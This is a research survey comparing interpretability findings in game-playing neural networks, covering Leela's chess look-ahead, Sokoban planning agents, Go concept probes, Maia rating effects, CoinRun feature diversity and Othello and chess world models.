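The look-ahead studies followed particular squares and heads that the researchers had reason to suspect. Lin and colleagues tried to break up every layer of a newer Leela network, BT4, into features that people could examine. Transcoders dealt with the parts that process each square separately. For the attention heads they used another tool, a low-rank sparse attention module, whose features have a strength on each square *i* of

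*z*ᵢ = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

where *v*ⱼ is the signal available on square *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that square *i* gives to it. If h7 gives 80% of its attention to d3, where the signal is 5, and the rest to squares with no signal, the feature has a strength of 4 on h7. A researcher can then see where the feature is active and also which square the information came from.

Each layer has 16,384 features of each type, for a total of nearly half a million in the whole network, but at most 30 of each type can be active on a square at once. Lin and colleagues trained the features on positions from Lichess, so the doubt about studying a self-play network through human games applies here too.

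Three players with chess ratings of roughly 2100, 2000 and 1000 rated the features for consistency, giving the transcoder features 4.15 out of 5 and the attention features 3.73. They might have rated the attention features higher if they had seen where the information came from. A consistent pattern can still be hard to describe, so the team also selected some features, wrote a rule for each and checked the rules by computer.

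The checks measure precision and recall. If a feature is active on 100 squares and the rule fits 90 of them, its precision is 90%. If the rule fits 900 squares in total, the feature is active on only 90 of them, so its recall is 10%.

| What the feature responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
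| Squares along a row that an opponent's rook covers | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| An opponent's queen threatening mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The square that the chosen piece will leave | 88.0% | 1.7% |

High precision with low recall means the label is too broad. For example, the feature for threats of mate responds to only a tenth of the cases its name suggests, and other features may respond to the rest. Lin and colleagues think the network often divides a human concept into finer ones, which their rules don't capture. They chose which features to list, so the table can't show what share of the half million features would pass such a test. They say some features remain hard to interpret, perhaps because of errors in the tool or because people can't recognise the pattern.

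### Why Leela hesitates over checkmate in one

In the team's main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from reaching h7. A beginner could find this checkmate, but Leela's network gives it 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

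For each candidate move, the researchers used steering to find the most influential features, then measured how removing each of these affected the later ones. The result is a diagram of the features that lead to a move. They tested parts of the diagram by altering the network or the board:

| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features carrying information from the bishop on d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
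| Make the network register h7 as a square that Black's rook defends | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Leave the pawn there but delete the feature that detects it | 90.6% |

The bishop features do what a chess player would expect, but turning them off lowers the move's probability by only about five percentage points. Subtracting twice their normal strength lowers it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that several layers hold similar information, which is consistent with the three features pointing in similar directions. But subtracting that much pushes the features below zero, so this result is weaker evidence of how the network normally works.

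The change to Black's rook is more convincing. A feature that marks squares the rook defends is correctly active on g7 but not on h7, because the knight is in the way. When the researchers copied this activity to h7, later features for a queen attack on that square weakened or disappeared, and the probability of the checkmate fell by two thirds. The network was therefore using the correct information that the rook did not defend h7.

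Deleting the feature that detects the pawn on g2 raises the probability of the checkmate by about 62 percentage points, nearly as much as removing the pawn itself. The pawn should not affect the choice, because the queen's capture ends the game with or without it. Lin and colleagues explain that the network gives too much weight to defence. In their account, the pawn protects the queen on h3 and helps to shield the king, so the network represents its position as stable and chooses a more conservative move.

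Their tests support parts of this explanation. The network's response to the pawn clearly matters a great deal, but the two links they tested account for only a small part of its effect. Deleting the pawn feature weakened another feature, related to exchanging queens, by 37%, but directly suppressing the exchange feature raised the probability of the checkmate by only about 3.6 points. Deleting the pawn feature also moved a signal from g2 to g7. This signal represents threats by an enemy rook or queen, and copying it to g7 on the original board reduced the probability of the pawn capture only from 35.8% to 32.6%.

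Such failures are also rare. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, so this position is useful for finding a weakness but less useful for describing ordinary play. It still resembles the forgotten puzzles, in which another Leela network also chose a safer move over a winning attack.

Lin and colleagues also applied the method to larger sets of positions, comparing the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features, or 7.05% of all the features involved. Leela seems to evaluate candidate moves largely through separate features. In another position, the team traced a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4, the same sequence as in the study by Jenner and colleagues. They found features for the rook's attack at h4 and others that carried this information back to g6. The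 two studies thus found a similar form of look-ahead, using different methods on different Leela networks.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Researchers have got further with much smaller agents that solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Sokoban has no opponent, so there is no self-play, but the agents learn entirely from their own attempts at computer-generated levels. They receive rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for every step. They have no search program or built-in model of what their actions will do.

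Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these agents. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps. The team drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and these usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

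To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built 200 levels where it could walk by a short route or a long one, and 200 more where it could push a box by either. It normally chose the short route. They then added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of the levels and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 27.8% of the walking levels and 4.1% of the box levels.

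Researchers had less success on standard difficult levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar agent and could predict its box pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. But changing the planned direction of a box changed what the agent did in only 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if they counted any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. Changing the planned direction of the agent's own steps worked in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the broader count. Tests on purpose-built levels with two clear routes may therefore exaggerate how easily people can control such an agent.

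The agent in the same study sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Its plans also improved faster during circles than at other times. The agent seems to have learned to walk around while it finishes its plan.

### Reading the plan from the weights

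In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the agent's 96 channels directly, without probes. Each channel holds one number for every square, and they found that 59 of the channels store parts of a path. If the agent plans to push a box down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

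Because the channels have simple meanings, the researchers could read much of the planning method from the weights between channels. Some weights start short pieces of path beside the boxes and targets. Others extend each piece by copying its activity to the next square in the same direction, or turn it when it can't continue. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path until the dead-end path disappears. If two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

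This account passed some demanding tests. When the researchers deleted the weights through which two competing directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, an agent that had trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They also found the same kinds of weights in four other agents trained from different random starting values.

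The weights also help with a disagreement between the earlier studies. Bush and colleagues thought the agent planned by evaluating possible routes, as a search does. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compared the value of complete plans, though they had low confidence in this result. The 2025 study found that paths do compete, but that the network doesn't record their lengths. A shorter path usually wins because it connects a box to a target sooner. This roughly matches the training reward, which penalises every step, although the agent doesn't represent that penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Whether the term fits depends on if a competition between paths counts as pursuing a goal.

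### How much has anyone explained?

The Sokoban agent is the best understood of these networks. Taufeeque and colleagues labeled 75 of its 96 channels, and their account of the weights applies to every level, whereas Lin and colleagues' diagrams each describe one chess position. Taufeeque and colleagues still call their explanation partial, because the other 21 channels have no label and channels outside the path system also affect performance. The agent has only 1.29 million weights, about one eightieth as many as the Leela network in the look-ahead studies.

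Researchers can describe a role for roughly 80 of the 360 attention heads in that Leela network. Nearly all of these heads follow the movement of one type of piece, and many probably have other functions too. Nobody has worked out the exact look-ahead procedure or how the late layers override it. The evidence also comes from tactical puzzles, so it doesn't show how the network chooses between quiet moves in an ordinary position.

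Lin and colleagues covered all of BT4's layers but left much of its computation unexplained. Their substitutes for the network's parts can miss up to 40% of the variation in each part's output. A single position can involve 57,600 active features, counting each square separately, and the diagrams in their main example keep only the 200 most influential for each move. People then have to interpret those features by hand, which the team has done for only a few positions.

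The design of these networks made this work easier. Leela and the Sokoban agent keep separate activations for every square, so researchers can look for information about a future rook move on the square where the rook will land. Maia-3, which learned from human games, has the same layout, and Monroe and colleagues found features in it for forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved. A network without this layout could be much harder to trace, whether it learned from people or from its own games.

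## How do networks trained on human games compare with networks trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers usually look inside one kind of network at a time. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, cites one study that probed planning in reinforcement learning agents and another that probed it in agents trained on examples. Scores from separate studies are hard to compare because the networks, concepts and test positions all differ. A direct comparison needs the same probes on the same positions, which one team has done in Go.

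### Reading Go commentators' words from two networks

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling its last liberty, an empty point next to the group. Players have a large vocabulary for what happens on the board, including *atari*, a threat to capture stones on the next move, and *ko*, a sequence of repeated captures. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used this vocabulary to probe one network trained by imitation and another trained by reinforcement learning.

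The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed games by players weaker than themselves. The team used 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments, and chose the 30 most frequent Go terms. For each term, a linear probe predicted from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained it. The probes tested for concepts as people use them, whereas most chess studies test for concepts as a programmer defined them. This makes the labels noisy, because a commentator may mention a capture that never happens or leave out an obvious one.

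The imitation network learned from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur, with a rating of about 1900. The other network was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program trained by reinforcement learning in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

A probe's score is how often it rates a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random position whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For *ko*, the probe on the imitation network scores 0.80, and the probe on ELF OpenGo scores 0.86.

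| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reading | Working out a coming sequence of moves | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space surrounded by one player's stones | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Overplay | An overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
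| Up | Towards the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Average of all 30 terms | | 0.68 | 0.70 |

ELF OpenGo scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, the same on four and lower on two. The two networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across the terms, so a term that was hard to read from one network was nearly always hard to read from the other.

The correlation partly reflects the words themselves. *Up* and *force* also have everyday meanings, so a probe on any network would struggle to predict when a commentator uses them, while a pincer is a simple pattern in a corner and easier to predict. Two networks with quite different representations could therefore rank the terms in much the same order. The closeness of the scores is better evidence that networks can form human concepts without human games. If they needed those games, ELF OpenGo should have scored clearly worse, but it scored slightly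 better.

Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo. In both networks, the patterns were easiest to read from early layers and the commentators' terms from later ones. The hardest pattern to read was the ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board. It was easier to read from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, which often played ladders badly.

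### Why the Go result is hard to attribute to training

The two networks differ in strength, design and input as well as in how they learned. ELF OpenGo is far stronger, though its reported rating of over 5000 comes from games against itself and is inflated. It takes as input the current position and several earlier ones, while the imitation network takes only the current position, with each stone's liberties already counted and a marker for ko.

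Tomlin and colleagues point out that these inputs may explain the gaps for *ko*, *eye* and *atari*, since the last two depend on liberties. But the imitation network receives the liberties as input, so *atari* should be easier to read from it, yet its score is lower. The game history could be a better explanation. A comment usually concerns the move just played, and ELF OpenGo, unlike the imitation network, can identify that move by comparing the last two positions. This would help with a term like *overplay*, which describes a move more than a position. Tomlin and colleagues don't think the input accounts for *overplay*. They suggest playing strength as a possible cause but did not test it.

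The trained imitation network also scored above chance much more reliably than an untrained copy of itself. No such control was reported for ELF OpenGo, so some of its small lead might come from its design rather than its training.

The difference in strength complicates the comparison most. The argument that human data supplies human concepts implies that imitation has an advantage when the networks play equally well. If stronger networks generally represent Go concepts more clearly, ELF OpenGo's strength could hide a benefit of human data in the weaker network. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning needn't make human concepts much harder to read, but it can't show that the source of the data has no effect.

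### Maia and Leela choose different moves

The chess programs Maia and Leela are a closer pair. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by modifying Leela's network design and training it on human games instead of self-play. They compared the two programs' moves but not their activations.

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether a weakened engine plays like a weak human. One way to weaken Leela is to stop its self-play training early. The researchers tested three versions of Leela, from weak to very strong, on positions from human games, and each predicted between 43.6% and 44.5% of the players' moves. Three versions of the original Maia, each trained on games by players in a different rating band, predicted between 48.8% and 51.4%. On games by players rated below 1600, the weakest Leela network predicted 40.5% of the moves, while the Maia trained on the weakest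 players predicted 51.5%.

A self-play network therefore doesn't go through a stage of playing like a human beginner as it improves. This matters when comparing self-play networks with human-trained ones at equal strength, because networks with the same rating may make different mistakes and may have learned different parts of the game.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also suggest that AI systems may be "uninterpretable" because they approach problems differently from people. Maia chooses more human-like moves, so players can relate to its behaviour more easily, but that alone doesn't make its activations interpretable.

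### What an imitation network represents at each rating

The original Maia was nine separate networks, one for each rating band. Tang and colleagues replaced them with one network, Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as input. Convolutional blocks first process the board without the ratings. Two attention blocks then combine the result with the ratings, and the output layer predicts a move.

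The team used 500,000 positions from Lichess and the same probing method used to find human concepts in AlphaZero. They ran probes just before and just after the attention blocks. After the blocks, Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position and its score for how well the pieces are placed became easier to read as the stated rating rose. The rating hardly affected how easy it was to read simpler facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen.

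The attention blocks made the evaluation-score concepts harder to read. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network, which is trained to imitate people, is adjusting for human imperfection. Beginners don't apply expert evaluations well, so an expert evaluation of the position does little to help predict a beginner's move, and the network may keep less of it in the layers that choose the move.

Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 to predict the game's result, the full list of legal moves, and details of the person's move, such as which piece it captured and whether it gave check, as well as the move itself. To list the legal moves, a network must compute whether it can capture the queen, so high probe scores for that kind of concept may come as much from the extra labels as from the human games. In a version of Maia-2 trained on less data, removing the legal moves and move details from training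 lowered the share of moves it predicted correctly from 52.7% to 52.1%.

### Why an imitation network's moves can understate what it represents

Jiao and colleagues' probes, which read 172 concepts from Maia-2 equally well at every rating, also worked at ratings they had not been fitted on, with average accuracy falling only from about 96% to 95.5%. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore stores these concepts in nearly the same directions whether it is imitating a novice or an expert.

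This is compatible with the rising scores that Tang and colleagues found for Stockfish's evaluation. All 172 concepts are yes-or-no facts that follow directly from the board, and 128 of them are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. An overall evaluation has to weigh many such facts. The rating seems to affect how the network weighs these facts more than how well it represents them, although the two teams measured different things and Tang and colleagues plotted only eight concepts.

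A simplified example shows how a network can represent a threat and still ignore it. Suppose the score for a move that saves the queen is

score = 4*t* − 3*b*

where *t* is 1 if the queen is under attack, and *b* is 1 at the beginner setting and 0 at the expert setting. A tempting alternative always scores 2. At the expert setting, saving the queen scores 4 and wins. At the beginner setting it scores 1, so the network predicts the blunder. A probe would find *t* equally well in both cases, and a new output layer that gave *b* no weight would save the queen in both.

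Training favors this arrangement because the same weights have to predict the moves of both experts who respond to the threat and beginners who miss it.

In the real network, retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to an average of 82.8% across 71 concepts. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each concept, using positions where the best move deals with that concept and the move predicted for low-rated players is a blunder. They then tested each layer on new positions of the same kind.

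The team also trained the layers only on states from the highest rating. When applied at the lowest rating, these layers still found 80.0% of the best moves. They could not have learned to correct the network's low-rated states one by one, because they were never trained on those states. The information that leads to a good move at high ratings is therefore present at low ones, in much the same form.

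The researchers chose positions where Maia-2 already finds the best move at high ratings, so the 82.8% figure doesn't mean that the network has a strong player's abilities at every weak setting. Each new layer was also specific to one concept. On positions involving other concepts, the new layers on average did worse than the original network in every rating band except the lowest, so somebody would need to know which concept mattered before choosing a layer. The tests covered no concepts that require planning several moves ahead.

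In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues left the output layer unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each concept and strengthened them while the network ran. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened randomly chosen features. The accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point. Strengthening the features recovered much less than retraining did, but it shows that the original output layer can respond to a concept if the signal is strong enough.

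These results complicate what would otherwise be the fairest experiment, probing a self-play network and an imitation network of equal playing strength. Maia-2 set to a beginner's rating plays like a beginner, but it has also learned to predict experts' moves. A self-play network that plays equally badly may have learned very little. If probes read more concepts from Maia-2, its training on expert games could explain the difference just as well as the fact that humans played those games. A network trained on games from a single narrow rating band, like each of the original Maia networks, would be a better match. Researchers could also retrain the output layers of both networks on the best moves and match the networks by how well they play afterwards.

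A self-play network can also contain a good solution and still play poorly, as Leela did on the forgotten puzzles. More training on such positions should reduce this error in Leela. But an imitation network has to reproduce people's mistakes to do its task well, so more training on the same games would not remove the gap between the solutions it contains and the moves it plays.

### Higher ratings make more use of deeper layers

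If the concepts stay in place while the moves change, something about the computation must change with the rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* looks for this change in a version of Maia-3 with 23 million weights and eight layers. Its author, David Litman, removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. Litman then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

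depth = Σ ℓ *m*_ℓ / Σ *m*_ℓ

Here ℓ is the layer number, starting from 0, and *m*_ℓ is the total effect of removing the heads in that layer one at a time. If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3 while layer 2 stays the same, the average depth becomes 4.

The main tests used forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the stated rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It rose at each of the 18 rating steps for all four types. These figures come from positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating.

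Other moves also shifted, but by less. The network's top-ranked blunders moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper even as their probability fell, so growing confidence in a good move doesn't fully explain the shift. Harder puzzles didn't show a larger shift, since the results for checkmates in one, two and three moves overlapped.

The network's internals resembled the example with layers 2 and 6. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as important for knight forks. At a rating of 2500, those two accounted for 30% of the total effect. The layer 2 head seems to link valuable pieces near each other on a diagonal, and the layer 5 head follows the knight's L-shaped move. These descriptions are based on the heads' attention patterns, so they are less certain than the measured effects.

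Jenner and colleagues found that Leela also has heads that follow knight moves. So a network trained on human games and one trained on self-play can develop the same type of component. But both designs give attention heads information about the board's geometry, so the similarity may come more from the design than from the games.

Comparing circuits in Maia-3 and Leela requires choosing which rating to give Maia-3. A researcher who studied it only at 700 could conclude that an early head contributes most to how it handles knight forks, but would reach a different conclusion from the same weights at 2500. The shift is modest, at less than one layer out of eight, and the full analysis covers only one size of network.

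### One design for human moves and for winning

In the Go study, the two networks had different designs. Maia-3 and the Leela network that Monroe and colleagues trained share one basic design, called Chessformer, but they still differ in several ways:

| | Maia-3, largest version | Leela's Chessformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | Human games on Lichess, 2023 to 2025 | Stored self-play games from a 2024 run |
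| Target for each position | The one move the person played | The search's preferences among all moves |
| Players' ratings as input | Yes | No |
| Weights | 79 million | 191 million |
| Layers | 8 | 15 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 6 million |

The two kinds of network also differ in their training targets. If a search divides its visits 60%, 30% and 10% among three moves, the network learns something about all three, whereas a human game shows only the move that was played. When Hammersborg and Strümke planned to train a copy of a Leela network, they chose its full move probabilities as the target because they expected these to carry more information than single moves, so that the copy would need fewer games. Leela's Chessformer may therefore have clearer features because of its richer targets, regardless of whether humans or networks played the games.

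Monroe and colleagues describe their design as more interpretable, but nearly all their analysis is of Maia-3. They trained a transcoder on two of its middle layers and found 8,192 features. The features come in an arbitrary order, so they used the first 20 from each layer as a rough random sample to describe. Of the 38 features they give descriptions for, they label six "not interpretable" and one only partly interpretable. Other descriptions are precise, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, or a square where the player's knight could give check.

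So about four fifths of the sampled features have some description. That share is probably higher than in the network as a whole, because the researchers chose these two layers after early tests suggested they were the easiest to interpret. They also wrote the descriptions themselves and didn't test them on new positions. The figure can't be compared with the chess players' ratings of Leela's features in the study by Lin and colleagues, because those ratings measured consistency.

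The team also analysed Maia-3's attention on 30,000 human positions. Each attention head in Chessformer adds together a geometric part, which helps it follow how pieces move, and a content part, which compares what the squares contain. For the same square in two different positions, the geometric patterns had an average correlation of 0.770 and the content patterns 0.230. For two different squares in the same position, the figures were 0.005 and 0.816. The geometric part therefore depends mainly on the attending square, while the content part picks out much the same important squares whichever square is attending.

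Monroe and colleagues show Leela's Chessformer only in a few example pictures. In one of its heads, the geometric part covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves near the end. They didn't measure this change across many positions or train a transcoder on the Leela network, so their study doesn't compare how interpretable the two networks are.

Leela's Chessformer also learned by imitation, but from an engine's games instead of people's. Even a full comparison of the two networks could therefore show only whether training on human games produces more interpretable networks than training on machine games, not whether learning by trial and error has a separate effect.

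### Copies of a reinforcement learning expert

Measuring the effect of trial and error requires the opposite comparison, between networks that behave the same way but learned differently. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) ran a small experiment of this kind with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train networks to control the robot. They then recorded 500 runs by a trained network, the expert, and trained a new network of the same design to imitate it. They repeated this for 18 network designs, training five imitators for each, and adjusted the training so that the imitators earned about as much reward as their experts.

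The researchers compared how finely each network divides up its input. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes that input on unchanged when it is positive. As long as the same neurons have positive input, the network's output is a linear function of the robot's state. When a neuron's input changes sign, a different linear function applies. The set of states where one such function applies is called a linear region.

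As the robot runs, its state follows a path through these regions. Cohan and colleagues measured the density of the regions along that path:

density = boundaries crossed / (number of neurons × length of path)

If a path of length 50 crosses 1,600 boundaries in a network with 64 neurons, the density is 1,600/(64 × 50) = 0.5. Dividing by the number of neurons makes networks of different sizes comparable.

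During reinforcement learning, the number of boundaries along the final network's path rose by about 50%. The imitation copies performed about as well as the networks trained by reinforcement learning but had different internal structures. They showed no similar general increase, ended with much lower densities, and crossed fewer boundaries while controlling the robot themselves.

Cohan and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. One is that a reinforcement learning network starts with clumsy movements and divides up the states it meets then, and later training has to build on those divisions. A copy sees the expert's full range of states from the start, so it may need fewer divisions. The other is that the copies' random starting weights were drawn by a different rule, which the researchers say can strongly affect the regions.

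It also measures complexity, which is only loosely related to whether people can understand a network. Fewer regions mean fewer linear functions to describe along a typical run, which could help somebody trace the computation. But even a few functions of 17 sensor readings could baffle a person, while many functions could be easy to follow if they varied in a regular way. Nobody in this study tried to explain either kind of network.

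Since the expert was a machine, the copies had no human habits or concepts to pick up. Any difference that remained after matching the starting weights would come only from the training method. In chess, researchers could also test the effect of human data by training three networks of the same design, one by self-play, one by imitating the finished self-play network, and one by imitating people. Comparing the first two would suggest what trial and error changes, and comparing the two imitators would suggest what changes with the games they learned from.

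## Does the variety of the training data matter more than who produced it?

The Go and Maia comparisons are between networks trained on human data and networks trained by reinforcement learning, but these networks also saw different ranges of positions. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games reach only a small fraction of the positions the rules allow, while a program that explores can reach many more. A difference that looks like an effect of human data may therefore be an effect of coverage, the variety of situations in the training data.

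Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves and experts choose one of the same three moves 99% of the time. In 10,000 visits to the position, each of the other 27 moves comes up about four times. If the players moved at random, each move would come up about 333 times. A network trained on the expert games gets very little evidence that the other 27 moves are legal.

### The same video game with few levels or many

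In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) varied only the coverage of the training data. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could train some agents on 100 levels and others on up to 100,000. All the agents learned by reinforcement learning and were rewarded only for collecting the coin.

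The researchers studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They calculated how much each part of the layer raised or lowered the network's forecast of success, then used an algorithm to reduce these effects to eight features. Two researchers judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the forecast made sense. Background scenery, for instance, should have no effect. They each scored two networks for each number of levels, and the table shows the average of the four scores.

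| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so scores on those levels did not reflect the difference. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

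The scoring was rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers didn't know how many levels each network had seen, but they could partly guess from how smoothly its forecast rose. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear. Even so, every score for networks trained on 300 or 1,000 levels was 22.5% or lower, and every score for those trained on 30,000 or more was 70% or higher.

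Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain the trend. It holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data is varied enough at that level. Features that people can name usually apply to many situations, and a network that can memorise its game levels gains nothing from learning them. CoinRun shuffles the layout of objects but has few visual patterns and simple rules of movement. This fits what the researchers found in the rest of the network, where the early layers seemed to have memorised arrangements of colour and the late ones mixed objects together in ways that were hard to decipher.

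They also tested whether the network used the features. When they edited the weights to remove the saw feature, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of a saw, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. Making the saws invisible to the original network raised that share to 32.2%, so the network must also have had other ways to detect them.

Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and variety alone doesn't seem to be enough. They generated new artwork for the game's objects, but one of their methods for picturing features still produced only clouds of colour. They suspect that the agent didn't need to learn more from the extra variety because it can play well using simple visual shortcuts.

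Varying one feature of the training data also doesn't make up for keeping another fixed. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, however many levels there are. When other researchers later moved the coin, agents trained on the usual levels ran to the far end and missed it.

### Othello games by champions and by chance

CoinRun involved no human data, but Othello-GPT, the network that predicts moves in Othello, allows a comparison between human games and more varied ones. Li and colleagues trained two versions with the same design, one on about 112,000 championship games and the other on 20 million random games.

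The championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random version. The best non-linear probe misclassified 9.4% of the squares in the championship version and 1.7% in the random one, so the board was easier to decode from the network trained without human games.

But that network had also trained on about 180 times as many games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Another experiment by the team suggests that coverage needn't be complete. They chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all possible games), and trained on 20 million of the rest. The error rate on ordinary random games rose only to 0.02%.

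### Why "black" and "white" were the wrong labels

Linear probes seemed to show that neither version had a simple representation of the board, until Nanda and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" in the random version. A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

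*c* = *m* × *t*

If the network represents *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe can only compute *w*₁*m* + *w*₂*t* + *b*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1. The probe's outputs for these two cases sum to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. Its outputs for the two white cases also sum to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions, whereas a probe for "mine" only needs *m*.

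The new labels also fit the rules of Othello, since a legal move traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, whichever colour the player has. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same encoding, with accuracy of up to 99.5%. It also reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

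The board represented in the network's activations doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often works out the legal moves before the layer where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. Editing the board in its activations still changes its moves at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

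A network can look opaque because people describe it in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravity uses this square, but someone looking for the distance itself could see the neuron as a distorted measure of it.

However, better labels didn't remove the difference between the two Othello networks. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues also tried their method on a network trained on human games and got poor results.

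### Human chess games in larger numbers

Karvonen suspected that the human Othello collection was too small, and trained a similar network on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The network received each game as text, one character at a time, without the board or the rules. Linear probes on the network identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

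Karvonen tested whether the network used this board by subtracting the direction for a piece the network was about to move. The share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. So a network trained on human games can have a readable board that affects its moves. This doesn't prove that the number of games was the problem in Othello, because the game and the size of the network also changed.

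The human games also taught the network about player skill, which random games couldn't. A probe on its activations classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then had the network play from positions reached by 20 random moves, which it seemed to treat as the work of weak players. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised its score against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

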